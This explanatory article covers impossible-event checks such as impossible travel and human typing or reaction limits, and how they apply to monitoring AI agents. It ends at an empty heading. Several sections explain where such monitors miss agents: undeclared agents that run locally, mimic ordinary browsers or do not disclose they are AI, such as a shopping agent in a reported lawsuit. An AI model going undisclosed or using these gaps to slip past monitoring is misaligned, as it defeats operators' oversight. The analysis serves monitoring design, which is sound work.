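# Impossible-event checks as tripwires for autonomous AI agents

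## What is an impossible-event check?

An impossible-event check is a rule in a security monitoring system that raises an alert when the events in a log could not all have happened under stated assumptions. The best-known example is impossible travel, where an account logs in from Chicago and then from Singapore half an hour later, faster than any person could make the trip. Such a rule is a tripwire, a fixed condition that raises an alert or stops activity as soon as it is met. Much of its appeal is that it works without information about the account owner's normal behavior and that an analyst can explain an alert in one sentence.

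Security teams wrote these rules for human users but now also have to monitor AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as a web browser or a company database. Agents don't physically travel, so whether the checks still work on them depends on the assumptions behind them.

### The travel rule

A login record holds a time and an IP address, the network address from which the connection came. A lookup service turns the address into a latitude and longitude. The rule then computes the great-circle distance between two logins (the shortest path over the earth's surface), divides it by the time between them, and compares the resulting speed with a maximum. Haque, Rahman and Sarker (2026), in *Trackly*, a description of a rule-based monitoring platform, use the haversine formula for the distance:

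a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2R · arcsin(√a)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the earth's mean radius, 6,371 km. For Chicago and Singapore, a is about 0.857 and d is roughly 15,000 km. Covering that distance in half an hour would require a speed of about 30,000 km/h, a little faster than a satellite in low orbit. An airliner at 900 km/h would need nearly 17 hours.

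Real logs contain such pairs. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) reproduces an anonymised record in which one account appears in Illinois at 21:14 and in Japan at 22:00, although the journey takes about 13 hours.

Whoever writes the check chooses the maximum speed. Haque and colleagues set theirs at 1,000 km/h, above the 800 to 950 km/h of commercial jets, to allow for errors in location. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, a published rule for Microsoft's login service, uses 800 km/h. Elastic describes that as faster than a modern airliner, but it is the bottom of the range Haque and colleagues give. The difference hardly matters for intercontinental pairs of logins, since the speed implied by Chicago to Singapore exceeds either limit thirtyfold.

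Elastic's other two settings probably matter more. The rule ignores distances under 500 km. Without a minimum distance, a 50 km location error between two logins a minute apart would register as travel at 3,000 km/h. The rule also compares only logins within a 90-minute window, so it would miss a login from Singapore five hours after one from Chicago, even though no traveller could make that trip in time.

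### What an alert refutes

The travel rule rests on four assumptions: one person uses the account, the recorded locations are correct, the recorded times are correct, and whoever logs in is physically at the place the login comes from. If all four held, the Chicago and Singapore entries could not both be in the log. Both are, so at least one assumption is false, but this deduction doesn't show which.

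Security teams usually suspect the first. In its documentation, Microsoft says only that the alert "might indicate" that a different user is using the same credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity to a system). That user could be a thief with a stolen password or a colleague who borrowed one.

The locations are often less reliable. Microsoft determines location by looking up the IP address, which identifies a connection rather than a person. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server that may be on another continent, so an employee in Chicago can appear to be in Singapore. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a dataset for studying how analysts handle alerts, gives the example of logins from London and Moscow thirty minutes apart and points out that both can be legitimate if the user is on a VPN. Elastic warns that mobile carriers can also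 make locations misleading, because they often route calls and data through regional hubs outside the user's home country.

Clock times can cause false alerts in less obvious ways. Suppose a company's offices log events in local time and nobody converts them to a common time zone. In winter, Singapore is 14 hours ahead of Chicago. If an employee logs in at Singapore airport, flies nearly 17 hours to Chicago and logs in on arrival, the trip would seem to have taken under three hours, at more than 5,000 km/h. The check would raise a false alert even though both entries show the correct local time.

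A travel rule also assumes that a login comes from wherever the user is physically located. Elastic's guidance mentions employees who work on virtual desktops, whose logins come from a cloud data centre while they are somewhere else. Although the rule was written for people, it already has to exempt "non-interactive" sign-ins, which software makes in the background to renew a user's access, because that traffic regularly leaves through cloud regions unrelated to the user's location.

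Some designers build this uncertainty into the score. In Haque and colleagues' system, impossible travel adds 0.4 to a session's risk score, and a session counts as high risk, the top category, only from 0.5. An impossible trip alone therefore triggers an ordinary alert, and a session needs a second sign, such as a device the account has not used before, to count as high risk. How often the innocent explanations are correct has to be measured, because it can't be deduced from the rule.

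### Impossible, impossible for a person, or only unusual

Monitoring products tend to list very different checks together, and it helps to sort these checks by what it would take to break each one.

A hard contradiction is a conflict with physics, logic or the system's own design, such as a log that shows a reply before its request. No user, human or otherwise, can make such an event happen, so either the record is faulty (because of a wrong clock or a forged or missing entry) or somebody misunderstands how the system works.

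A human limit is a level of speed or endurance that no person, or almost no person, can exceed. An account that types a 300-word message key by key in one second has exceeded one. Impossible travel also exceeds a human limit, because no passenger can get from Chicago to Singapore in half an hour. People often describe it as a matter of physics, but physics allows a signal to cover that distance, roughly 15,000 km, in about a twentieth of a second.

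An anomaly is an event that is unusual for an account but possible. Someone who has only ever logged in from Chicago and then logs in from Singapore twenty hours later has had time to fly there. To call this login suspicious, a system needs a baseline, which is a record of the account's normal behaviour. An impossible-event check doesn't need one, so it can fire on an account's second login. Microsoft has a separate detection for each kind of event. Its "impossible travel" detection compares the time between two events with the time the trip takes. Its "atypical travel" detection also considers whether a location is unusual for the user, and it needs a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first.

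The labels are not always reliable. Haque and colleagues' platform treats more than 50 actions in under a minute as "bot-like", but a quick shopper clicking through a catalogue could reach that rate. A rule like this is therefore a fixed tripwire but not an impossible-event check.

### Intrusion detection and cloned phones

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, one of the founding works of the field, includes both fixed limits and baselines. Denning hypothesized that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally, and that the abnormality will show up in the audit records, which log who did what to which file or program. The model builds a profile of each user's normal activity and offers several statistical tests for comparing new activity with it, such as checking whether a count is too many standard deviations from its past average.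 The simplest test ignores the user's past and compares a count with a fixed limit, such as a number of failed passwords within a short time. Such a limit is based on experience of what break-ins look like, but a legitimate user who forgets a password can still exceed it.

Phone companies have used checks for actual impossibility to detect cloned mobile phones. A mobile phone of the early 1990s broadcast two identification numbers without encryption, so anyone with fairly cheap equipment could intercept them, program them into another handset, and make calls that were billed to the victim. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes two methods that phone companies used against this. Collision detection looked for calls on one account that overlapped in time. Velocity checking, essentially an impossible-travel check, used the places and times of consecutive calls to determine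 whether one person travelling at a reasonable speed could have made them. The paper gives the example of a call from New York followed 20 minutes later by one from Los Angeles.

Fawcett and Provost tested these checks, which the industry considered reliable, on four months of call records from the New York area. Each test set held 5,000 account-days (one account's calls over one day), a fifth of them fraudulent. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 80% of the time. Collision and velocity checks together were right 82% of the time. At $5 for each false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of missed fraud, never raising an alarm cost about $18,100 per test set. Using the two checks cost about $17,600, a saving smaller than the variation between test runs. Fawcett and Provost's own detector, which learned a baseline for each customer, was right 92% of the time and cost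 about $5,400.

Nearly all the errors were missed fraud. The checks were accurate when they fired, but only after repairs. Some early false alarms came from calls that had dropped and reconnected through a neighbouring cell. The two cells' clocks disagreed, so one customer seemed to be making two calls at once. Fawcett and Provost patched the detectors to recognise such cases.

The misses had a different cause, which no patch could remove. The check looks for conflicts between the customer's calls and the thief's, so it has little to compare when the customer keeps the phone only for emergencies. Many days of fraud passed without a single overlapping call or impossible journey. The same weakness applies to computer accounts, where the check can expose an intruder only while the owner is also active.

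### AI agents, declared and undeclared

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent if it works with little human oversight, pursues a broad goal by breaking it into steps, can change things in its surroundings, and copes with loosely worded tasks. In practice, the survey requires at least three tool calls made without step-by-step instructions.

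A login system records only a credential and one or more sessions. A session is a continuous period of access under one login or token. One account may have many agent instances, which are separate running copies of the same agent, each with its own session. The log may or may not show that any of these instances is software, and how well the four assumptions hold depends on whether it does.

An undeclared agent acts through an account or connection presented as a person's. It need not be hostile, and the account's owner may even welcome it. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued, partly because Perplexity did not disclose when the agent was shopping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). On August 4, 2026, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judges reasoned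 that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left that ruling in place in September. The ruling concerns who is responsible for the access, and doesn't help Amazon's engineers tell from a log whether a customer or a program is clicking.

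An undeclared agent violates the assumptions that an account has one human user and that this user must physically travel between logins, and the people watching do not know it. Human limits are most useful here because the account is presented as a person's, and a record that no person could have produced is evidence against that. But the travel rule can suggest a theft that did not happen, or miss the agent. If the agent runs on its provider's servers in Singapore while its owner works in Chicago, the log will show the same pair of logins as at the start of this section, though nobody has stolen the account. If the agent runs on the owner's own computer, both connect from the same address, so there is no distance to measure. Staufer and colleagues found six products that connect from local or residential addresses and identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.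 For 21 of the 30 products, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the user is an AI. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify their origin.

A declared agent acts under an identity known to belong to software, so nobody assumes that one person in one place is behind it. Two instances may routinely use one credential from Chicago and Singapore in the same second, and an alert about this would add no information. Microsoft lists six risk detections for agents registered with its identity service, and none concerns travel. Several are anomaly checks against the agent's own baseline, such as a spike in sign-ins or access to resources the agent does not usually touch. Clocks are still assumed to be correct, so hard contradictions remain impossible, such as a declared agent answering a request before the request exists.

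A company can also write new assumptions for its declared agents if it can distinguish them in its logs. How agents should be identified is still unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to help access systems distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and log its actions under its own non-human identity. They ask for advice on whether such an identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The answer affects which assumptions a company can use in a check. For example, a rule that each identity has only one running instance makes sense only if the company issues identities that way.

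The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. But an agent can be internal to one company and external to another. An employer may register an agent and log everything it does under the agent's own name. The agent may then visit a shop's website through a browser that looks like anyone else's, so it is not declared as an agent in the shop's log.

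## How often are impossible-travel alerts false?

No good public data exist on the false positive rate of impossible-travel alerts, meaning the share of innocent logins that the check flags. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a US national laboratory, where a travel check flagged about one login in 200. Seven months of further monitoring there produced 73 alarms involving impossible travel, none of them a confirmed break-in. Stolen accounts are so rare that even a much more accurate check would mostly flag innocent people.

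An alert counts as false here if nobody used the account without permission. The trip in the log may still have been impossible.

### How innocent users end up in two places

A VPN can make one person appear to be in two countries at once. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (2022), by a Microsoft employee writing as assafyatziv, describes how this can happen without the user switching anything on or off. Someone working from home has a laptop that sends Office 365 traffic directly through the home connection but GitHub traffic through a company VPN that exits in another country. A VPN's exit can also change automatically. In *Demystifying Impossible Traveler Detection* (2025), a guide by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks to its own product, a user appears to jump from Canada to the United States because the VPN has switched gateways to balance load or replace one that failed.

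Phones cause similar jumps. A roaming phone often reaches the internet through its home carrier, so a traveller's phone can appear to be in its home country on mobile data and on another continent once it joins the hotel Wi-Fi.

Companies trigger false alerts when several offices share one internet exit. An employee at the Singapore office may appear to be at headquarters in Chicago, while the phone on their desk appears to be in Singapore. Palo Alto Networks recommends that companies exempt their exit addresses and any device they manage.

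Relays are harder to exempt, because a user can log in through almost any machine. *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks* (Javed, 2016) studied logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. One employee was on the laboratory's Wi-Fi, logged in from France three hours later, and was back on the Wi-Fi 20 minutes after that. The employee had been using a supercomputer in France. Logins also appear to come from somewhere other than the user's location when they pass through a rented cloud server, or when an AI agent uses its owner's account from a provider's data centre.

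Some impossible-travel alerts are false because the location is wrong. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four widely used location databases against 37,302 observations from schools and measurement devices with known coordinates in 175 countries. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. The databases store one location for each range of IP addresses, and about 70% of the mobile ranges covered places more than 100 km apart. Carriers add to the problem by putting subscribers from a wide area behind shared addresses.

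A typical mobile error of 200 km would not set off a rule like Elastic's, which ignores distances under 500 km. Larger errors matter more, and even on fixed connections the worst tenth were off by hundreds of kilometres. Comparing countries instead of coordinates avoids most of these errors, since each database put fewer than 1% of observations in the wrong country. But those mistakes are clustered, with two of the databases placing 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. A company with staff in Fiji could therefore get the same false alert repeatedly. Locations in login records are probably less accurate than these figures suggest, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, which are often VPN or shared carrier addresses.

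### How Microsoft suppresses false alerts

Microsoft's method, as assafyatziv described it in May 2022, first groups a user's activity into visits. A visit covers what the user did in one country during a session, including the browsers and internet providers used. The system keeps visits from the last couple of days.

It excludes addresses that don't represent a physical location, such as those belonging to a VPN service or a cloud provider, which it identifies from its location data and from address ranges the customer has configured. It also excludes failed logins, because someone unsuccessfully guessing a user's password from abroad could otherwise make that user appear to have made an impossible journey.

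The system compares new activity with the stored visits. Two visits too close in time for air travel can become an incident, unless they are similar enough, for example because both use the same browser. Microsoft also avoids alerts for neighbouring countries, though it locates visits more precisely than by country "when it is required".

The system then labels each visit normal or suspicious, based on the user's profile and evidence from the login service. The profile records the user's usual locations, devices and activities. The login evidence includes whether the user passed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, like a code sent to a phone) or used a registered device. The system raises an alert if either visit looks suspicious and otherwise suppresses the incident. An employee who appears to be in both Chicago and Singapore would probably not trigger an alert if they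 used a registered laptop in one place and a registered phone in the other, but a thief in Singapore with a stolen password and an unknown computer probably would.

This filtering has two drawbacks. Thieves also use VPNs and cloud servers, and a thief who connects from an excluded address cannot trigger the alert. The system also needs a baseline for each user, because after filtering it looks for journeys that are both impossible and unusual for that user.

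Microsoft says these changes cut false positives by almost 75%. It doesn't give the starting number, so this could mean a fall from 1,000 false alerts a day to 250, or from eight to two. It also doesn't say how many real thefts the filters hide.

Vendors' severity ratings suggest that they don't much trust these alerts. Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible traveler* documentation rates the VPN-login version of the alert "low" by default. The rating drops to "informational" if the connection comes from a VPN or proxy and rises to "medium" if some other feature of the login is unusual. No variant is rated "high". The company warns that a simple rule that flags anyone who logs in from two countries within an hour can produce hundreds to thousands of alerts a day, depending on the size of the organisation. Microsoft's list of detections gives no severity for either of its travel alerts, but Microsoft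 always rates a leaked password as high risk because it has checked that the password works.

### What researchers have measured

Javed's work at the Berkeley laboratory is the best available evidence on a travel check used by itself. The laboratory has several thousand employees, many of whom log in remotely. Javed assumed a speed of 50 miles per hour for trips under 200 miles, and 500 miles per hour plus an hour for take-off and landing for longer ones. Over five months this rule flagged nearly 6,000 impossible journeys, mostly because people were also working through machines at partner institutions. Javed then changed the system to flag only jumps that were new for that user, which left 955.

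In a three-month test of the improved version, 599 of 120,015 logins (0.5%) involved a new impossible journey. Nobody investigated all 599, so 0.5% is the rate at which the check fired. The false positive rate must have been almost the same, unless the laboratory had hundreds of thefts it never noticed. Other organisations could have quite different rates, since few have so many staff who work through distant computers.

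Javed considered 0.5% far too high for the travel check to be useful on its own. The final detector raised an alarm only when a login showed at least two of three signs: a new impossible journey, an address the laboratory had no reason to trust, and a version of the login software that was new for the user. Over another seven months, it raised 89 alarms, or two to three a week, 73 of which involved an impossible journey.

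Javed found innocent explanations for most of the alarms in the logs. Sixteen involved a mobile network, and at least twelve others came from errors in the location database, which placed some addresses in the middle of Kansas because it had no location for them more precise than the United States. Ten alarms remained unexplained, so the laboratory's security staff wrote to the users. Four had been travelling and two sometimes used a VPN or proxy. One account was shared with a collaborator in China, so the alarm had correctly detected two users, but nobody had stolen the account. Another case was still under investigation when Javed finished.

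The detector did catch the one break-in the laboratory knew about in those seven months, but because the address and software version were new, not because of the travel check. Javed settled most of the other cases without asking the user, so a theft that looked like an ordinary business trip could have gone unnoticed.

*Safeguarding academic accounts and resources with the University Credential Abuse Auditing System* (Zhang and colleagues, 2012) reports a much better result. It describes a system that included a check for logins from several countries in a short time. In a two-week trial at two universities, with tens of thousands of accounts and millions of logins, the system helped identify 125 compromised accounts with no false positives. Javed doubts that this would hold elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues labeled accounts as compromised partly by using rules about suspicious travel, then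 gave their detector similar rules as inputs, so it may have just learned to reproduce the labels.

Other detectors that Javed reviews had trouble with false alarms even though they used more information. One system at a supercomputing centre with about 5,000 users caught all 20 known compromises in three years of records, but it also flagged around a hundred users every day.

Newer work hasn't answered this question. Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, report that 94.4% of their best detector's alerts were correct. However, they used only synthetic data, in which 15% of the records were attacks. Real attacks are many thousands of times rarer, so with the same error rates, nearly all of the detector's alerts would be false.

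### Why rare thefts make most alerts false

*Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how rare account takeovers are. It covers a year of logins at a service with 3.3 million users, run by the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. Telenor's security team identified 87 takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, or about seven per million. The true number may be higher, because the team may have missed some.

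Suppose a company has a million sessions a day, ten of which are compromised. A travel check that detects 90% of compromised sessions would find nine of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the rate at Berkeley, it would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 legitimate sessions. An analyst who opens an alert would then have less than a 1% chance of finding a compromised session.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates. If C means that a session is compromised and A means that the check raises an alert, then

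P(C | A) = P(C) · P(A | C) / [P(C) · P(A | C) + P(not C) · P(A | not C)]

= 0.00001 · 0.9 / (0.00001 · 0.9 + 0.99999 · 0.001) ≈ 0.009

The result, P(C | A), is the check's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. P(C) is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are compromised. Because the base rate is so low, catching all ten compromised sessions would raise the precision only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to about 8%. For half the alerts to be correct, the check could flag no more than nine uncompromised sessions in a million.

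Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to security monitoring. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In the longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20 and only one in 100,000 of the harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false.

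Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. There were no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If so, analysts may stop reading alerts from a travel check with 1% precision, and could then miss the nine correct ones it raises each day. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time for burglars to defeat an alarm is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

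### Adding a second signal

Requiring a second suspicious signal can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose the company has another signal, independent of the travel check, that detects 90% of compromised sessions and flags 1% of innocent ones. It would flag about eight of the nine real thefts that the travel check found, but only ten of the 1,000 false alerts. The analyst would then have 18 alerts a day instead of 1,009, and nearly half would be real, but one more theft would be missed.

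This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two signals are independent. Under that assumption, an innocent session that has triggered the travel check is no more likely than any other innocent session to trigger the second signal. Real signals are rarely independent, because one innocent cause can trigger several of them.

The scoring system of Haque and colleagues, for example, adds 0.4 for an impossible journey, 0.2 for a new country and 0.1 for the use of a VPN. An employee who turns on a VPN with an exit abroad could trigger all three rules with that one action and score 0.7, easily enough to count as high risk.

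Javed's figures allow an estimate of the size of this effect. Of the 120,015 logins in the three-month test, 599 showed a new impossible journey, 310 came from an untrusted address and 131 used a new software version. If the three signs had been independent, only two or three logins should have shown two of them together, but 47 did, nearly 20 times as many. Travel probably explains a good part of this, since someone on a trip may log in from an unfamiliar network on a different device.

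If 30% of the innocent sessions that the travel check flagged at the imaginary company also triggered the second signal, instead of 1%, there would be 300 false alerts alongside the eight real ones. Precision would fall from 45% to under 3%.

Combining signals can still help a great deal. It cut the number of logins flagged by Javed's detector from 599 to 47. In *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), a long-term study of login checks, using the IP address and the browser's user-agent string together led to significantly fewer extra identity checks than using either alone. A travel check probably works best with a signal that fails for different reasons. For example, a device's registration with the company doesn't depend on where a database places its IP address. Microsoft reports that adding device registration and multi-factor authentication to its method "decreased the number of false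 positives dramatically".

### Why teams challenge users before blocking them

If more than 99% of alerts are false, a company that blocked every flagged session would lock out about 1,000 innocent people a day while stopping nine thieves. Most systems therefore have an intermediate response, usually called a challenge or step-up authentication, that requires further proof of identity. Pandey and colleagues, for example, let a session continue if its risk score is below 50, require multi-factor authentication at 50 or above, and restrict the session at 80 or above.

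*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) treats this as a choice between accepting, challenging and rejecting a login. Accepting risks a loss from fraud, rejecting risks turning away a real customer, and a challenge causes every user some delay and annoyance but also produces new evidence. Suppose that a missed theft costs $1,000, a wrongly blocked customer costs $20, a challenge costs 50 cents, and thieves always fail the challenge. For a travel alert with a 0.9% chance of being real, accepting the login costs about $9 on average and blocking it costs nearly $20, so the 50-cent challenge is the cheapest option. Blocking would become cheaper than a challenge only if the alert were more than 97.5% likely to be real, and even the alerts from two independent signals are only 45% likely to be real.

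These figures are invented, and thieves do sometimes pass the challenge. A thief who also controls the victim's phone can answer it, and others send repeated login prompts until a tired user approves one. A challenge can also confirm a suspected theft, because the real owner may receive a prompt they didn't ask for. Microsoft has a separate detection for when users deny and report such a prompt.

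Wiefling and colleagues measured how often a real service would have to challenge its users. Their system compared the address, internet provider, country and browser of each login with earlier ones, but did not calculate travel speeds. They set it to stop a chosen share of attackers, most of them simulated, and replayed the service's legitimate logins. To stop 99% of attackers who knew the victim's country, browser and device, the system had to challenge the typical user at every fourth login, once the user had logged in 12 times. Stopping 90% required a challenge at every twelfth login. Stopping 78% of the 87 real takeovers required a challenge at every sixth.

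A false positive rate of one login in four is tolerable only because the user can type in a code and carry on. But with strict settings, people who used the service less than once a month had to prove their identity almost every time, and Wiefling and colleagues warn that some may no longer be able to do so after months away.

A challenge at login also requires the system to calculate the risk before it lets the user in. Microsoft calculates both of its travel detections offline, after the sign-in, so the security team can only demand new proof of identity or end the session.

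## How fast is too fast for a person?

A travel check can use an airliner's speed as its limit. A limit on how fast a person can type, click or react is harder to set. Studies of typists, sprinters and professional gamers show roughly where human ability ends. They also show that the limit depends on what the system counts as an action and how precisely it records the time. An account that exceeds a well-chosen limit is almost certainly using software, but plenty of honest people use software that types, clicks or loads pages for them.

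### Typing speed

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) covers 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 English sentences. They averaged 52 words per minute (counting five characters as a word), with a standard deviation of 20. The fastest tenth typed more than about 78 words per minute, and the very fastest reached 120 or more. The average gap between key presses was 239 milliseconds (ms). No volunteer seems to have averaged below about 60 ms, or 200 words per minute.

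A designer can turn such data into a limit in two ways. A physiological floor is the shortest time in which any human body could do something. A percentile limit is a speed that only a chosen share of people exceed, such as the fastest 10% or 0.1%. For a 300-word message, the choice can make a difference of more than two minutes:

| Limit (words per minute) | Where it comes from | Shortest permitted time for 300 words |
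|---|---|---|
| 78 | The fastest tenth of volunteers exceed it | 3 min 51 s |
| 112 | Three standard deviations above the average | 2 min 41 s |
| 200 | The lowest average gap, about 60 ms | 1 min 30 s |

A percentile limit has a predictable error rate, but the errors keep falling on the same people. If one employee in a thousand types faster than the limit, a company with 10,000 employees has about ten who could set off the alert whenever they write a long email.

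A cutoff three standard deviations faster than the average is still a percentile. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about one person in 740 is faster than that, and some of the volunteers were too. The method also works badly when the data are wide and lopsided. Applied to the gaps between keys, it gives a minimum of −96 ms, which would mean pressing the second key before the first.

Percentiles also depend on the people and devices in the sample. Dhakal and colleagues recruited mostly young visitors to a typing-test website, 72% of whom had taken a typing course. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) found that 37,370 volunteers averaged 36 words per minute on phones. A limit based on phone users would flag many ordinary people at desktop keyboards.

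A floor avoids most of these errors but misses more software. A floor set at 200 words per minute would flag a program that enters 300 words in one second but not one that takes two minutes to enter them.

### Why one short gap proves little

A limit on average speed doesn't apply to individual key presses. Fast typists often press a key before releasing the previous one, a technique known as rollover. Most of the fastest tenth in Dhakal and colleagues' study did this for 40% to 70% of their key presses. People can also type familiar letter pairs very quickly. In *Keystroke Dynamics as Part of Lifelogging* (2020), which analyses logs of everyday typing, one participant typed "ou" with an average gap of 58 ms.

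*KeySense* (2026), which describes a system for ten-finger touchscreen typing, estimates from earlier recordings that about 1% to 4% of gaps between genuine keystrokes are 100 ms or shorter. At 2%, a 300-word message of 1,500 characters would contain about 30 such gaps. A check that fired on any one of them would flag almost every long message a person writes.

A run of short gaps is much stronger evidence than a single one. If each gap had an independent 2% chance of being that short, ten in a row would occur about once in 100 quadrillion tries. Real gaps aren't independent, since a fast typist makes many short ones, so the true odds are far less extreme. But a person who averages 100 ms per key for a whole message is typing 120 words per minute, which only the fastest volunteers managed.

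Imprecise clocks can also make people look too fast. Dhakal and colleagues expected their timestamps to be accurate only to within 10 to 15 ms on an ordinary computer, mainly because a computer following the USB standard checks the keyboard for input every 10 ms. Two key presses 8 ms apart could therefore get the same timestamp, which would make the typist's speed appear infinite.

### The false-start rule in athletics

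In athletics, sensors in the starting blocks measure how soon each sprinter pushes off after the gun. A reaction time under 100 ms automatically counts as a false start, on the reasoning that nobody can respond to the gun so quickly and the runner must have begun to move before hearing it.

Most people's times are well above this limit. In *Coordination Aspects of an Effective Sprint Start*, trained sprinters took 152 ms on average and college students took 169 ms, and nobody in either group took less than 131 ms.

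Elite runners come closer. At the 2022 world championships in Oregon, seven men started in the final of the 110-metre hurdles. Six reacted in 108 to 145 ms, according to World Athletics' *110 Metres Hurdles men* (2022). The seventh, Devon Allen, reacted in 99 ms, and officials disqualified him for being a thousandth of a second too early. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Eagles’ Devon Allen disqualified from 110 meter hurdles* (2022) reported that they did not let him run under protest. Letting him run would have kept the question open until someone had examined the evidence, as a login challenge does.

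The limit of human reaction time is unlikely to fall exactly between 99 and 100 ms. RunBlogRun quoted the sports writer Steve Magness, who called 0.10 seconds "an arbitrary standard". The site also published a count of reactions under 115 ms in the men's 100 metres and 110-metre hurdles at world championships. There were none in 2011, 2013 or 2015, two in 2017, three in 2019 and 25 in 2022. Human reflexes can't have improved that much in three years, so the count casts doubt on the measurements themselves. Johnson (2022), in *Devon Allen DQ Update*, also argued that something was drastically different about the reaction times in 2022.

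Earlier research shows how equipment can produce such a change. *On the apparent decrease in Olympic sprinter reaction times* attributes sprinters' seemingly faster reactions at successive Olympics to lower thresholds in the sensors. The sensors register a reaction when the force on the block passes a threshold. Force takes time to build up, so the same push passes a lower threshold sooner. This doesn't prove that anyone changed the threshold in 2022, but an error of one millisecond would have been enough to disqualify Allen.

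A fixed force threshold may also treat runners unequally. Women reacted more slowly than men on average at the 2004 Olympics, according to *On the Implications of a Sex Difference in the Reaction Times*. The equipment could account for part of that difference, since a less powerful runner may take longer to reach the same force. Such a runner could begin moving slightly too early without registering a false start.

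The study of Olympic reaction times recommends estimating the human minimum as the average minus three standard deviations. This method suits sprinters better than typists because sprinters' reaction times fall in a narrower range. But if those times follow a bell curve, about one honest start in 740 would still count as false. So even a limit that people call physiological may be a percentile estimated from the fast end of a sample.

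The false-start rule catches runners who anticipate the gun. A runner can easily move 20 ms after the gun, but not in response to it. Similarly, if a log shows a click on "Approve" 20 ms after the button appeared, a program may have made it, but so may a person who was already clicking on that part of the screen.

### AlphaStar's actions per minute

Gamers have argued over whether a program was acting faster than people can, a question closer to the monitoring of AI agents. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time, and they measure their speed in actions per minute (APM). In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported an average of 277 APM for the program, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and DeepMind concluded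 that AlphaStar had not won by clicking faster.

Many observers disagreed, and the raw counts turned out to be misleading. Five days after publishing them, DeepMind added that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire hot-keys. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared what AlphaStar and MaNa were doing when they acted fastest. In their second game, AlphaStar averaged 495 actions per minute over its busiest five seconds, and MaNa averaged 615 over his. MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units, mostly without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where most of its actions were precisely timed commands.

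In a sample of other professional games, Korzekwa found that players often peaked at about 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, but could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. On six occasions, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 APM in combat for over five seconds.

DeepMind based AlphaStar's speed cap on human statistics, but the cap allowed up to 600 actions per minute over five seconds. A person may reach that rate by repeating keys that do little, while a program that wastes no actions can use it to control a battle in a way no person could.

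DeepMind then set stricter limits with TLO's help. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a monitoring layer that limited the new version to 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, or 264 per minute. The program also had to move a camera around the map, as human players do, and took about 110 ms to act on what it observed.

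Even this cap is hard to compare with human speeds. A second article, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), states in a footnote that one of the program's actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap of 264 could appear as 792 APM. A five-second cap also lets a program use all 22 actions in the first second, a momentary rate of 1,320 per minute.

Under these limits, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part. Its peak speeds were well below those of humans, so a check for inhuman speed would probably have missed it.

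### A speed threshold in financial law

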